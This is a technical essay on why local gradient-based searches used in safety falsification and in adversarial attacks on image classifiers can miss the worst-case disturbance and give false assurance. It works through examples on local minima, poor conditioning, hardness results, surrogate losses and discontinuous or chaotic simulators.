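# How local gradient-based optimisers can give false assurance in verification

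## Verification as a search for the worst case

Falsification is the search for conditions under which a system breaks a safety requirement. Engineers run such searches on simulated aircraft, cars and power grids before the real ones operate, and machine-learning researchers run them on image classifiers, where they are called adversarial attacks. Many of these searches use a local gradient-based optimiser, which starts from one set of conditions and repeatedly steps in the direction that reduces safety fastest. This method is quick, but it can stop far short of the worst conditions and leave an engineer with false assurance that the system is safe.

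For example, *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) simulates five or ten drones that fly to a goal through wind while keeping in contact over radios of limited range. The designer chooses the flight paths but not the wind, which is described by a small neural network and exerts at most 0.5 newtons of drag on a drone. The designer has no control over 1,280 numbers, which set the wind field and, according to the paper's appendix, the strength of each radio link. These numbers are the disturbance parameters, written φ, and the set Φ contains every φ within the allowed limits.

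One simulated flight lasts 30 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds, so 600 steps. At each step the simulator boils the radio network down to a single number, λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix (the graph Laplacian) built from the links between drones. A well-knit network has a large λ₂, and a network that has split in two has a λ₂ of zero. Simulated links fade smoothly with distance, so λ₂ approaches zero without quite reaching it, and Dawson and Fan count a value close to zero as a failure. With c for that threshold, the safety margin is

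m(φ) = (the lowest λ₂ during the flight under φ) − c

A margin above zero means that the swarm held together throughout, and a margin below zero means that it came apart at some moment. The true worst case is the lowest margin over the whole allowed set, together with the φ that produces it:

m* = min m(φ), over all φ in Φ

Papers differ in whether they write this search as a minimisation or a maximisation. Dawson and Fan look for winds that maximise a function that rises as the network's connections weaken. Attacks on classifiers maximise a loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's output is. This lowers the classifier's margin, the lead of the correct label over its closest rival. Both problems can be rewritten as minimising m(φ), where a value below zero counts as a failure.

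### What a search can establish

A search ends by returning some allowed φ̂ and its margin m(φ̂). Since m* is the lowest margin there is,

m(φ̂) ≥ m*

whatever the search did. If m(φ̂) is negative, m* is negative too, and φ̂ is a counterexample that anyone can feed back into the simulator. It makes no difference how crude the search was. If m(φ̂) is 0.2, the true worst case might be 0.19 or it might be below zero, and the inequality allows both. A thorough search of a safe system and a poor search of an unsafe one can return the same number, so a positive margin needs some separate argument that the search covered Φ well enough.

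The same inequality applies to the robust accuracy figures quoted for image classifiers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that checking every allowed change to an image is generally computationally intractable, so an attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

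Even a counterexample proves only that the simulated system fails. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that their method cannot find failures their simulator leaves out. They also describe how it can report failures that would not happen in reality. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object aside, their model can predict that the object tips over when the drop from static to sliding friction would have kept it upright on a real table.

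Verification in the strict sense means proof. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a malicious driver could make the automated cars behind crash, defines it as a mathematical guarantee covering all inputs and all initial states. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, state the task in terms of the margin, as showing that m* stays above some positive threshold, and point out that no algorithm can solve this problem in general. For narrower classes of system, exact solvers can, given enough time, either find a counterexample or prove that none exists.

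Falsification does not try to prove the universal claim, but looks for a single φ with a negative margin. Finding one disproves the claim, while a search that finds none leaves it undecided. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless says that testers can deem a system safe if they have found no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, or if the estimated probability of failure is low enough. The first criterion is only as reliable as the exploration is thorough. The survey lists ways to measure thoroughness, such as the radius of the largest ball in the disturbance space that contains no tested point, but that radius is hard to compute when there are many dimensions.

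Random testing supports the other route. A tester draws φ from a distribution meant to match real conditions, runs the simulator N times and counts failures. If no run fails, Corso and colleagues give the bound 2·exp(−2Np²) on the chance that the failure probability is p or higher. Getting that bound under 5% for p = 1% takes about 18,400 clean runs. A direct calculation requires only 299, because a system that fails with probability p passes N independent runs with probability (1 − p)^N, which for p = 1% falls below 5% at N = 299. Small samples provide little assurance under either calculation. *Reference-Model-Guided Distributed MPC for UAV Swarm Formation Flying Under Switching Directed Graphs* (2026) evaluates a safety constraint for drones in wind with twenty independent trials. Even if all twenty were clean, they would be compatible, at the same 5% level, with a failure rate of nearly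 14%.

More runs would give a more precise estimate of how often failures happen under the assumed distribution, but they would not bound m*, because a wind pattern that occurs once in ten million flights can still make the swarm fail. A low failure rate may be enough for an operator worried about ordinary weather, but someone defending against an attacker who picks the conditions needs to know the worst case.

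*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Edsger Dijkstra's remark to that effect, notes that exhaustive testing is an exception, since trying every input of a function with finitely many inputs proves it correct. The swarm can't be tested exhaustively because its parameters are continuous. Even if each of the 1,280 parameters could take only two values, there would be about 10³⁸⁵ combinations.

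### Gradient steps, projection and restarts

Some guide through the allowed set is therefore necessary, and the gradient is the obvious one. The gradient of m at φ, written ∇m(φ), is a list of slopes, one per disturbance parameter, each giving the rate at which the margin changes as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient lowers the margin faster than an equally long step in any other direction. Repeating such steps, and returning to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it, gives projected gradient descent (PGD):

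φₖ₊₁ = Π( φₖ − α ∇m(φₖ) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π replaces a point outside Φ with the nearest point inside it. A step size that is too small wastes simulations, while one that is too large overshoots the minimum.

PGD is a standard attack on neural networks largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). In that paper, each pixel of an image can change by at most a fixed amount, and the step keeps only the sign of each slope, so every pixel moves by the same α. The same kind of step can be applied to a toy wind with two components, each limited to the range −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose the search is at (0.4, −0.1), and the margin falls as the first component rises and as the second drops. With α = 0.2, the step leads to (0.6, −0.3). The first component is now over the limit, so projection cuts it back,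 giving (0.5, −0.3). Dawson and Fan instead build the limit into their wind model, whose last operation levels off at the maximum speed, so no setting of the parameters can exceed it.

The result of a PGD run depends on its starting point. The usual precaution is to restart it from several random points and keep the lowest margin found. Restarts cannot make the answer worse, since higher margins are discarded, but each requires a full run. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) recommends restarts because they explore the input space more widely. Its own attack draws each new starting point at half the distance of the closest counterexample found so far.

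Evidence on how much restarts help is mixed. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many widely separated points, but the final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports results for a classifier of small photographs that suggest restarts can matter more. Lengthening the attack to 100 steps, without restarts, lowered robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%, but on a subset of 1,000 images, so part of the gap could come from the choice of images.

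The two findings can both be true. If an image's final margins cluster tightly around zero, some will fall on each side, so the lowest of a thousand runs can flip a label that a single run leaves unchanged. The conjecture also compares PGD only with other gradient methods, and Mądry and colleagues accept that there may be isolated points with far higher loss that none of their restarts reached. They therefore have evidence about which m(φ̂) a gradient search will return, but much less about m*.

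### Gradients through a simulator

Neural networks are built so that their gradients can be computed, because training requires them, but a flight simulator is an ordinary program with no built-in way to compute gradients. The older way to get its gradient is finite differences, which involves changing each parameter slightly in turn, rerunning the simulation, and recording the change in margin. For the swarm, each gradient takes 1,281 simulations, one for the starting point and one for each of the 1,280 parameters.

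Automatic differentiation removes most of that computation. Every simulation step consists of elementary operations whose derivatives are known. Software such as the Python library JAX records these operations during a run, then applies the chain rule backwards from the margin through all 600 steps to φ. This single backward pass yields every slope. Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic*, use JAX in this way to search for disturbances that spoil a spacecraft's rendezvous plan, and note that it is typically much faster than finite differences. According to their 2023 paper, computing gradients increases running time two- to threefold, and this increase hardly depends on the number of parameters.

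Gradient search is attractive mainly because each simulation yields 1,281 numbers, the margin and its gradient, instead of the margin alone, for perhaps three times the computation. The 2023 experiments compared two sampling methods that explore by random moves, one guided by gradients and one not. The gradient-guided version usually needed fewer iterations, as few as half, and its lead grew with the number of parameters. The paper's results for the swarm are inconsistent, since it lists formation flight both among the tasks where the two versions performed alike and among those where the gradient-guided version clearly did better.

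### Requirements over time

Losing contact is a simple failure to score, but many requirements involve order and timing, such as that a vehicle reach its goal within 100 seconds and avoid obstacles on the way. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for expressing such requirements. It combines inequalities about measured quantities using "and", "or", "not" and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and it has a rule for turning any such requirement into a margin. "Always" takes the minimum over time, because one bad moment breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the maximum, because one good moment is enough to meet it. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. A positive margin means that the simulated run met the requirement, and a negative margin means that it did not. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues treat a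 margin of exactly zero as undecided.

In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Either separation alone keeps them safe, so the margin at each moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100), and the margin of the whole flight is the smallest margin over time. Suppose the aircraft are closest when they are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically. The margin is then 30, the larger of −50 and 30, so the flight passes. If the vertical distance were 90 feet instead, the margin would be −10, the larger of −50 and −10, and the flight would be a counterexample.

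Nesting minima and maxima in this way leaves kinks in the margin, at points where a different moment or a different inequality takes over. If the simulator itself is differentiable, the margin still has a gradient almost everywhere, whether or not it is convex. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the margin has no gradient to follow because it is neither convex nor smooth. They use global search, which explores the whole allowed set without gradients. Dawson and Fan's 2022 paper instead replaces each minimum and maximum with a smooth approximation and differentiates through the result.

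Following the gradient may not lead to the true worst case, even when a gradient exists at every point. According to the same paper, its optimiser can easily get caught in local minima. Poor conditioning, non-differentiable or chaotic dynamics and masked gradients can also stop a local search early.

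## Theory: why a local search can stop far from the worst case

### Local minima and the arithmetic of restarts

A local minimum is a point whose margin no nearby point improves on. The slope there is zero, so a gradient search stops, even if distant points are far worse for the system. One disturbance parameter is enough to show how this produces false assurance. Let φ range from 0 to 10, with the margin

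m(φ) = 0.2 + 0.04(φ − 4)², for φ from 0 to 9

m(φ) = 5.6(φ − 9.5)² − 0.2, for φ from 9 to 10

The first formula gives a wide dip whose lowest margin is 0.2, at φ = 4. The second gives a narrow dip that reaches −0.2 at φ = 9.5. The dips meet at φ = 9 in a ridge where the margin is 1.2. The true worst-case margin is −0.2, so the system is unsafe.

Suppose PGD searches this margin with signed steps of length 0.1. At φ = 8.9 the slope is 0.08 × 4.9, or about 0.39, so the search moves left to reduce the margin. After 49 steps it reaches φ = 4 and stops with a margin of 0.2. Extra steps would not help, because the search has converged. At φ = 9.1, only 0.2 from the first starting point, the slope is 11.2 × (−0.4), or about −4.5, so a search from there moves right and reaches the counterexample at 9.5 in four steps.

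The search reaches the narrow dip only from starting points between 9 and 10. This interval, the dip's basin, covers 10% of the allowed range. The probability that ten random restarts all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In that case, all ten return a margin of 0.2, and an engineer could easily take their agreement as evidence that 0.2 is the true worst case.

The formula for random testing applies to restarts too. If a basin has share p, n independent random restarts all miss it with probability

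(1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent restart has probability p = 0.001 of a hit, the probability that all of 1,000 restarts miss is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes n = 2,995 restarts. For small p, the number needed is close to 3/p.

Shares this small arise easily when there are several parameters. If a dip takes up 10% of the range of each of three parameters, its share is 0.1³ = 0.001. With ten such parameters, its share is one in ten billion, and the search needs 30 billion restarts for a 95% chance of hitting it. The total number of parameters matters less than the number in which the dip is narrow. If only three of the swarm's 1,280 parameters have to be within a particular tenth of their range, p is still 0.001.

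A tester does not know p in advance, but can use the formula to estimate an upper limit for it. A thousand restarts without a counterexample make it unlikely, at the 5% level, that failing basins have a combined share above 0.3%, but they do not rule out a smaller share. Random testing has to hit the failing region itself, while a gradient search only has to start in the basin around it. In the example above, the margin is negative on 3.8% of the range and the basin covers 10%. That difference is too small to make up for the dozens of steps in a typical gradient run, so random sampling would find the failure with less computation. If the same two percentages held for each of ten parameters, the basin would be about 17,000 times larger than the failing region, and the gradient search would need far less computation than random sampling.

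### Poor conditioning

A search can also stop too early when there is no local minimum to trap it. The condition number of a function at a minimum is the ratio of its steepest curvature to its shallowest, where curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. Consider a margin with two parameters:

m(φ₁, φ₂) = 3,000 φ₁² + 0.3 φ₂² − 0.1

The curvatures are 6,000 and 0.6, so the condition number is 10,000. The only minimum is at (0, 0), where the margin is −0.1, and every starting point lies in its basin. Ordinary gradient steps, whose length depends on the slope, need a step size below 2/6,000. With a larger step size, φ₁ overshoots zero by more each time and the search diverges. But a step size below this limit moves φ₂ towards zero very slowly.

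Suppose the search starts at (0.01, 1), where the margin is 0.5, with a step size of 1/6,000. The first step takes φ₁ to zero and the margin to 0.2. After that, each step multiplies φ₂ by 0.9999. After 100 steps φ₂ is still 0.99, and the margin is 0.194. With the fixed step size that has the best guaranteed rate, 2/(6,000 + 0.6), each step multiplies the size of the error in each parameter by 9,999/10,001, so 98% of the distance to the minimum still remains after 100 steps.

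The search would find a counterexample after about 5,500 steps. An engineer with a budget of 100 steps would see the margin drop sharply and then level off, changing by about 0.00006 per step, as if the search had converged to a safe value.

The slope along φ₂ is still 0.59, so the search has not reached a local minimum and can still improve. A stopping rule that checks the gradient would detect this, but one that checks only recent progress would not. The gradient check also depends on the choice of units, since measuring φ₂ in units a thousand times smaller makes the slope a thousand times smaller.

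More steps or rescaling would solve this problem, though neither would have moved the earlier search from φ = 4. Replacing φ₁ with ψ = 100φ₁ makes both curvatures 0.6, and a single step of size 1/0.6 then reaches the minimum. Signed steps, which ignore the size of each slope, also work well when the shallow direction lies along one parameter, but not when it runs diagonally across two, because the steep direction then determines both signs.

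### What the hardness results prove

Better optimisers can overcome particular local minima and cases of poor conditioning, but there are limits to what any algorithm can guarantee. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) establishes one for neural networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input x into max(0, x). The limit concerns deciding whether some input satisfies one set of linear constraints while the resulting output satisfies another. Searching for a counterexample is a problem of this kind, because the input must be within the allowed limits and a wrong label must outscore the right one.

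The paper's appendix argues that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network. But an algorithm that could always quickly find a counterexample or show that none exists could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Inputs of 1 and 0 represent true and false, and 1 − x represents "not x". For a clause with inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

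y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The y values of n clauses add up to n only if the assignment satisfies every clause. Deciding whether the network can output n is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

Since real inputs are continuous, the proof must also exclude values between 0 and 1. The paper tries to do this by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to be between 0 and a tiny number ε. As printed, this condition allows x = 0.5, where the sum is 0. The result still holds, because requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0 instead leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

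NP-completeness rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns the hardest networks that anyone could construct, and training does not normally produce networks that encode logic problems. Exact solvers face the same limit as gradient search, because each ReLU can be on or off, and n of them give up to 2ⁿ cases.

Katz and colleagues argue that a solver can still perform reasonably in practice. They tested theirs, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are about 10⁹⁰ conceivable cases, but the solver could discard nearly all of them. It proved one property for 41 of the networks, in an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four.

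Kornowski, Padmanabhan and Shamir (2024), in *On the Hardness of Meaningful Local Guarantees in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, prove a limit that does not depend on P ≠ NP. It applies to any algorithm that learns about a function only by querying points. Each query can reveal the value, the gradient and even the exact shape of the function in a small neighbourhood, and the algorithm can use randomness and all earlier answers to choose its next point. For every such algorithm, they construct a function of d variables that defeats it. With probability at least

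1 − 2T·exp(−d/36)

none of the first T points queried is even close to being a local minimum. Within any distance δ of each point, for δ up to 1, there is another point whose value is lower by more than δ/100.

The constructed function's value never changes by more than the distance moved, and it has no misleading local minima, since every point where the slope is close to zero is a global minimum. But it has kinks, so the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to the function a short distance away. On smooth functions, gradient descent reaches points that are nearly as low as their neighbours, and the number of steps required does not grow with d.

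With 1,280 variables, the number of parameters in the swarm, the theorem limits the chance of success to less than 0.1% after a trillion queries. With 100 variables, the formula is already uninformative at nine queries, because the guaranteed probability of failure falls below zero. The theorem is therefore of little use for problems with few parameters.

The paper's definition of a "local" algorithm also covers simulated annealing, evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation, because they too get information about the margin only through queries. Switching to global search therefore does not avoid the bound, but using an exact solver does, because it uses the network's weights instead of querying points.

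The relevance of this result to a real system depends on how closely the system's margin resembles the constructed function. Margins built from nested minima and maxima have kinks, as do ReLU networks, and a discontinuous simulator violates even the theorem's limit on how fast values can change. But Kornowski and colleagues tailor each function to make a particular algorithm fail, and they do not claim that such functions are common in practice.

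### Optimising the wrong quantity

A search that always found the global optimum could still miss a counterexample if it optimised something other than the margin. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that standard attacks on classifiers have this flaw. An attacker wants to raise the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This error has no useful gradient because it jumps between two values, so attacks usually maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.

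Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error. It is a sound choice for training because reducing the bound to zero also reduces the error to zero. But an attacker who maximises cross-entropy may not find an error, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and an attacker can make it produce either of two outputs. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 11%, one rival has 9%, and the other eight have 10% each. The classifier is still right, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. In the second, the correct label has 49% and a single rival has 51%. The classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises this loss picks the first output and reports no counterexample.

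The appendix to the paper shows that this can happen with a very simple classifier with two inputs and three labels. The labels' scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so the classifier correctly picks the first label. The attacker may move the point by a distance of up to 0.8.

| | Highest cross-entropy | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, 0.57) |
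| Scores of the three labels | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Margin | 0.2 | −0.13 |
| Classifier's answer | Correct | Wrong |

The change in the left-hand column is the global maximum of the loss, so more restarts or steps would not help an attack that maximises it. The change brings the correct label's score down towards both rivals' scores at once, which raises the loss more than letting one rival overtake it. The calculation gives the same result for every distance limit between about 0.71 and 1.

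The problem arises only with three or more labels. With two, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls, so the two objectives have the same optimum. With K labels, the prediction must be correct if the loss is below ln 2, because the correct label then has more than half the probability, and must be wrong if the loss is above ln K, because the correct label then has less than 1/K. Between those values, the loss alone does not determine whether the prediction is correct. For three labels this uncertain range is 0.69 to 1.10, and both columns of the table fall inside it. The range widens with more labels.

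Minimising the margin itself fixes this problem. Robey and colleagues run a separate search for each wrong label, lowering the correct label's lead over that label alone, and keep the result with the smallest lead. They prove that this procedure finds a counterexample whenever one exists, provided each search reaches its global optimum. In the three-label example each search is linear and easy to solve exactly, but in a deep network it can still get stuck in local minima.

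Their experiments support both points. They tested their attack, BETA, on nine leading image classifiers, using 30 steps and one start per wrong label. The robust accuracies were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than those from AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks run with more steps and restarts. But AutoAttack's figure was lower every time, so BETA must have missed some counterexamples despite having the right objective.

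It is less clear how much the wrong objective inflates measured robust accuracy in practice. On a network trained against PGD, robust accuracy was 45.9% under 40 steps of PGD and 43.6% under ten steps of BETA. But BETA computes a gradient for every wrong label at each step, so it used about 90 gradients per image to PGD's 40. On a later checkpoint from the same training run, PGD gave the lower accuracy, 39.5% compared with 40.2% for BETA.

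### When a local search is enough

Other theoretical work explains why simple gradient attacks so often succeed. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with random weights that classify inputs by the sign of a single output. For an input of d numbers with length √d, the size of the output and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is almost linear at that scale. A step of roughly constant length is therefore enough to flip the sign. Relative to the input, this step is about 1/√d, or 1% for an input of 10,000 numbers, up to a constant factor.

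The result holds with high probability if the number of neurons is less than exponential in d, with somewhat stricter conditions for ReLUs. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had already proved a similar result for random ReLU networks whose layers get progressively smaller. For most inputs to these networks, gradient descent with small enough steps is guaranteed to find a counterexample.

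These theorems concern untrained networks, and they guarantee a counterexample, which need not be the worst case. Bubeck and colleagues also note that some trained networks resist single-step attacks but remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and that this is still hard to explain theoretically. A system that reaches verification is more like those trained networks, since its designers have usually removed the failures that were easiest to find.

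Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give conditions under which a local search does solve its problem globally. Their method replaces the hard limit on the disturbance with a penalty that grows with its size. They work with a loss to be maximised, but in terms of the margin the search minimises

m(φ) + (γ/2)·‖φ − φ₀‖²

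where φ₀ is the undisturbed condition and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has an upward curvature of γ in every direction. If the margin's downward curvature is never more than L, and γ is larger than L, the sum curves upwards everywhere. It then has a single minimum, and gradient descent converges to it quickly from any starting point. For a loss to be maximised, the same condition makes the inner problem strongly concave, meaning that it has a single peak.

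Solving this problem gives a proof of safety within a certain distance. If V is the lowest value of the penalised margin, every φ within distance r of φ₀ satisfies

m(φ) ≥ V − (γ/2)·r²

If the right-hand side is positive, there is no counterexample within that distance. The inequality gives a lower limit on the true worst case, whereas an ordinary search gives only an upper limit. But the subtracted term grows with γ and with the square of r, so with a penalty strong enough to remove the local minima, the inequality can certify only small disturbances.

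The curvature condition also excludes many systems. The one-parameter example fails it because the sharp ridge at φ = 9 has unlimited downward curvature, which no finite γ can offset. ReLU networks can fail it for the same reason, so Sinha and colleagues use a smooth alternative to the ReLU and offer no guarantee for ReLU networks. They also offer no guarantee when the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in Mądry and colleagues' attack, because a penalty on the largest pixel change does not add curvature in every direction.

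They report that the penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images in an experiment with handwritten digits. When they halved γ to allow larger disturbances, this condition failed for more than 10% of the images, and they describe their method in that setting as a heuristic like any other. They suggest checking the condition approximately by computing second derivatives at each training image. This check can also give false assurance, because the curvature may be acceptable at the image but too strong a short distance away.

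## Discontinuous and chaotic dynamics, and what smoothing restores

Local minima and poor conditioning can stop a search even when the gradient describes the nearby margin accurately. In many simulators, even a correctly computed gradient describes the nearby margin poorly, because collisions, friction and switching controllers make the margin jump, and chaotic motion makes it rise and fall over tiny distances. The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces the margin with a function that varies more gradually. This can restore a useful gradient, but it also changes the margin and can hide a failure.

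### Jumps and steep ramps

Suppose a car brakes automatically when its sensor picks up an obstacle strongly enough. A disturbance φ between 0 and 1 weakens the signal, and from φ = 0.5 onwards the brake does not engage. The margin is

m(φ) = 0.5, for φ below 0.5

m(φ) = −0.5, for φ from 0.5 to 1

Half of the values in the allowed range are counterexamples. But the slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so a gradient search that starts at φ = 0.49 never moves and returns a margin of 0.5. Checking the gradient does not reveal the problem, because the slope is zero on a flat stretch, just as it is at a minimum. Random testing would need only two runs on average to find a failure.

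A slight slope can make the result worse. If the margin before the jump were 0.5 + 0.1φ, the gradient would lead the search away from the failures and towards φ = 0. Image rendering creates similar jumps where one object hides another, and classifiers with masked gradients can be just as flat.

Many simulators replace a jump with a steep ramp. In the standard model of friction, for example, the force reverses abruptly when the direction of sliding reverses, and simulators often spread this change over a narrow range of speeds. If the car's margin falls from 0.5 to −0.5 over a band 0.001 wide, its slope is −1,000 inside the band and still zero everywhere else, so a random starting point has a 99.9% chance of having a zero gradient. From inside the band, a step size of 0.01 would move φ by 10, and projection would then put it at 1. That point is a counterexample here, but if the failing region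 had ended at 0.9, the search would have jumped over it.

### Sensitivity that multiplies over time

Small steps through a smooth simulator can still produce an enormous gradient. The simulator computes each state from the one before, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, φ). The Jacobian of a step is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, so it describes how a small change in the old state affects the new one. By the chain rule, the derivative of the final state with respect to an earlier one is the product of the Jacobians of all the steps in between.

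If every step enlarges the change by 10%, 200 steps multiply it by 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Over 600 steps, the length of a flight in the drone simulation, the factor would be about 7 × 10²⁴. If every step instead shrinks the change by 10%, 200 steps reduce it to less than a billionth of its original size, and the gradient with respect to early disturbances is almost zero.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace exploding gradients to the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which describe how strongly it stretches or shrinks changes in particular directions. They find the problem in recurrent neural networks, physics simulations and the training of learned optimisers. One example is the Ant, a four-legged robot in the Brax physics simulator. As the simulated episodes get longer, the loss becomes more jagged and its gradient varies more. They tried to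 train a controller by differentiating through 400 steps, but the training failed.

An exploding gradient also implies that the margin has many local minima. If the margin stays between −1 and 1, it cannot keep a slope of 100 million over a distance of more than 0.00000002, so it has to turn back, and it does this repeatedly across the allowed range.

A standard example of chaos, the logistic map, shows what this does to a search. Start with x₀ = φ, between 0 and 1, apply xₜ₊₁ = 4xₜ(1 − xₜ) thirty times, and let the margin be

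m(φ) = φ + x₃₀ − 0.01

Without x₃₀, the slope would be 1 everywhere, and any gradient search would go straight to the counterexample at φ = 0. But x₃₀ gives the margin about 537 million dips, none wider than three billionths. A search with small enough steps stops in the nearest dip, at a margin of about φ₀ − 0.01, where φ₀ is its starting point, so it returns a positive margin from 99% of starting points. Larger steps would jump from dip to dip without any useful direction.

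Metz and colleagues examine two common remedies, truncation and clipping. Truncation differentiates through only a few steps at a time, and clipping limits the length of the gradient. Either can keep training stable, but a truncated gradient omits the effect of an early gust on a much later collision, and clipping does not correct a misleading direction. They also consider estimating the gradient from function values alone.

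Gradients through smoother physics can be much more dependable. *Mosaic* (Rehmann, Zimmermann and Häfner, 2026) compared 14 programs that simulate heat flow, solid structures and fluids. The twelve that can compute gradients gave almost the same gradient directions as finite differences, with a cosine similarity above 0.999, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the benchmark's optimisation tasks, all programs that produced gradients reached similar optima. However, these tasks are deliberately simple, and on longer simulations of three-dimensional flow, three programs returned infinite or undefined gradients after a few hundred steps.

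An engineer would at least notice an undefined gradient. Checking a gradient against finite differences confirms only that the derivative is correct, so agreement gives limited reassurance. In the braking example, the zero slope would pass this check everywhere except right beside the jump.

### Two ways to estimate a smoothed gradient

Randomised smoothing replaces the margin at φ with its average over random noise:

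m̄(φ) = average of m(φ + w)

Here w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each parameter. In the braking example with σ = 0.1, the jump becomes a gradual descent with a slope of about −4 at φ = 0.5. At φ = 0.4 the slope is still about −2.4, so a search at that point would move towards the failures.

The simulator does not give this average directly, so a search has to estimate its gradient from samples. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compare two ways of doing this. They optimise controllers, minimising an average cost, but the mathematics is the same for a search that minimises a margin. The first-order estimate averages the gradients at N noisy points:

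(1/N) · Σ ∇m(φ + wᵢ)

The zeroth-order estimate uses only margins:

(1/N) · Σ [m(φ + wᵢ) − m(φ)] · wᵢ/σ²

Each term multiplies a random move by the change in margin it causes, so a move that lowers the margin contributes a term pointing in the opposite direction. The average of the terms gives the slope of m̄. The formula requires no differentiation, so it also works for a simulator that provides no gradients.

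Both estimates are correct on average if the margin is continuous and its slope is suitably bounded. Suh and colleagues prove that the zeroth-order estimate remains correct on average when the margin jumps. They use a step function much like the braking example to show that the first-order estimate does not. Every noisy sample lands on one of the two flat stretches, where the gradient is zero, so the first-order estimate is exactly zero, while the smoothed slope at the jump is about −4.

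The samples are also identical, so their variance is zero. An engineer who judges the estimate's accuracy by the spread of the samples would conclude that the estimate is exact. Taking a million samples instead of a hundred would make no difference.

Replacing the jump with a continuous ramp makes the first-order estimate correct on average, but individual estimates can still be far off. With a ramp 0.001 wide and σ = 0.1, a sample drawn around φ = 0.5 has about a 0.4% chance of landing on the ramp, where the gradient is −1,000, so the average is again about −4. A batch of 100 samples has a 67% chance of missing the ramp, and then both the estimate and its observed variance are zero. Each sample that hits the ramp adds −10 to the estimate, so no batch of 100 can give an estimate close to −4.

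Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". An estimate has it if, with probability at least 1 − β, the estimate lies within S of some value that differs from the true average by at least Δ. A single sample in the ramp example meets this definition with β = 0.004, Δ = 4 and S = 0, because at least 99.6% of the time it is zero, which differs from the true average by at least 4.

The true variance is large, about 4,000 per sample, but almost all of it comes from rare events that a small batch will probably miss. Narrowing the ramp makes the simulation more realistic and the true variance larger. When the ramp becomes a jump, however, the variance drops to zero and the estimate is wrong even on average.

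For a standard error of 10% at the centre of the ramp, the first-order estimate needs about 25,000 samples, while the zeroth-order estimate needs about 60. But the zeroth-order estimate can also miss the jump. At φ = 0, the jump is five standard deviations away, and only about one sample in 3.5 million crosses it. Within practically every batch, all the margins are identical, so this estimate is also zero with zero variance.

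### Contact, chaos and the number of parameters

Suh and colleagues show how these errors affect an optimiser in several simulated tasks. In one, the aim was to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall that absorbs the impact. The first-order search got stuck on a flat stretch of the objective, while the zeroth-order search found the best throw.

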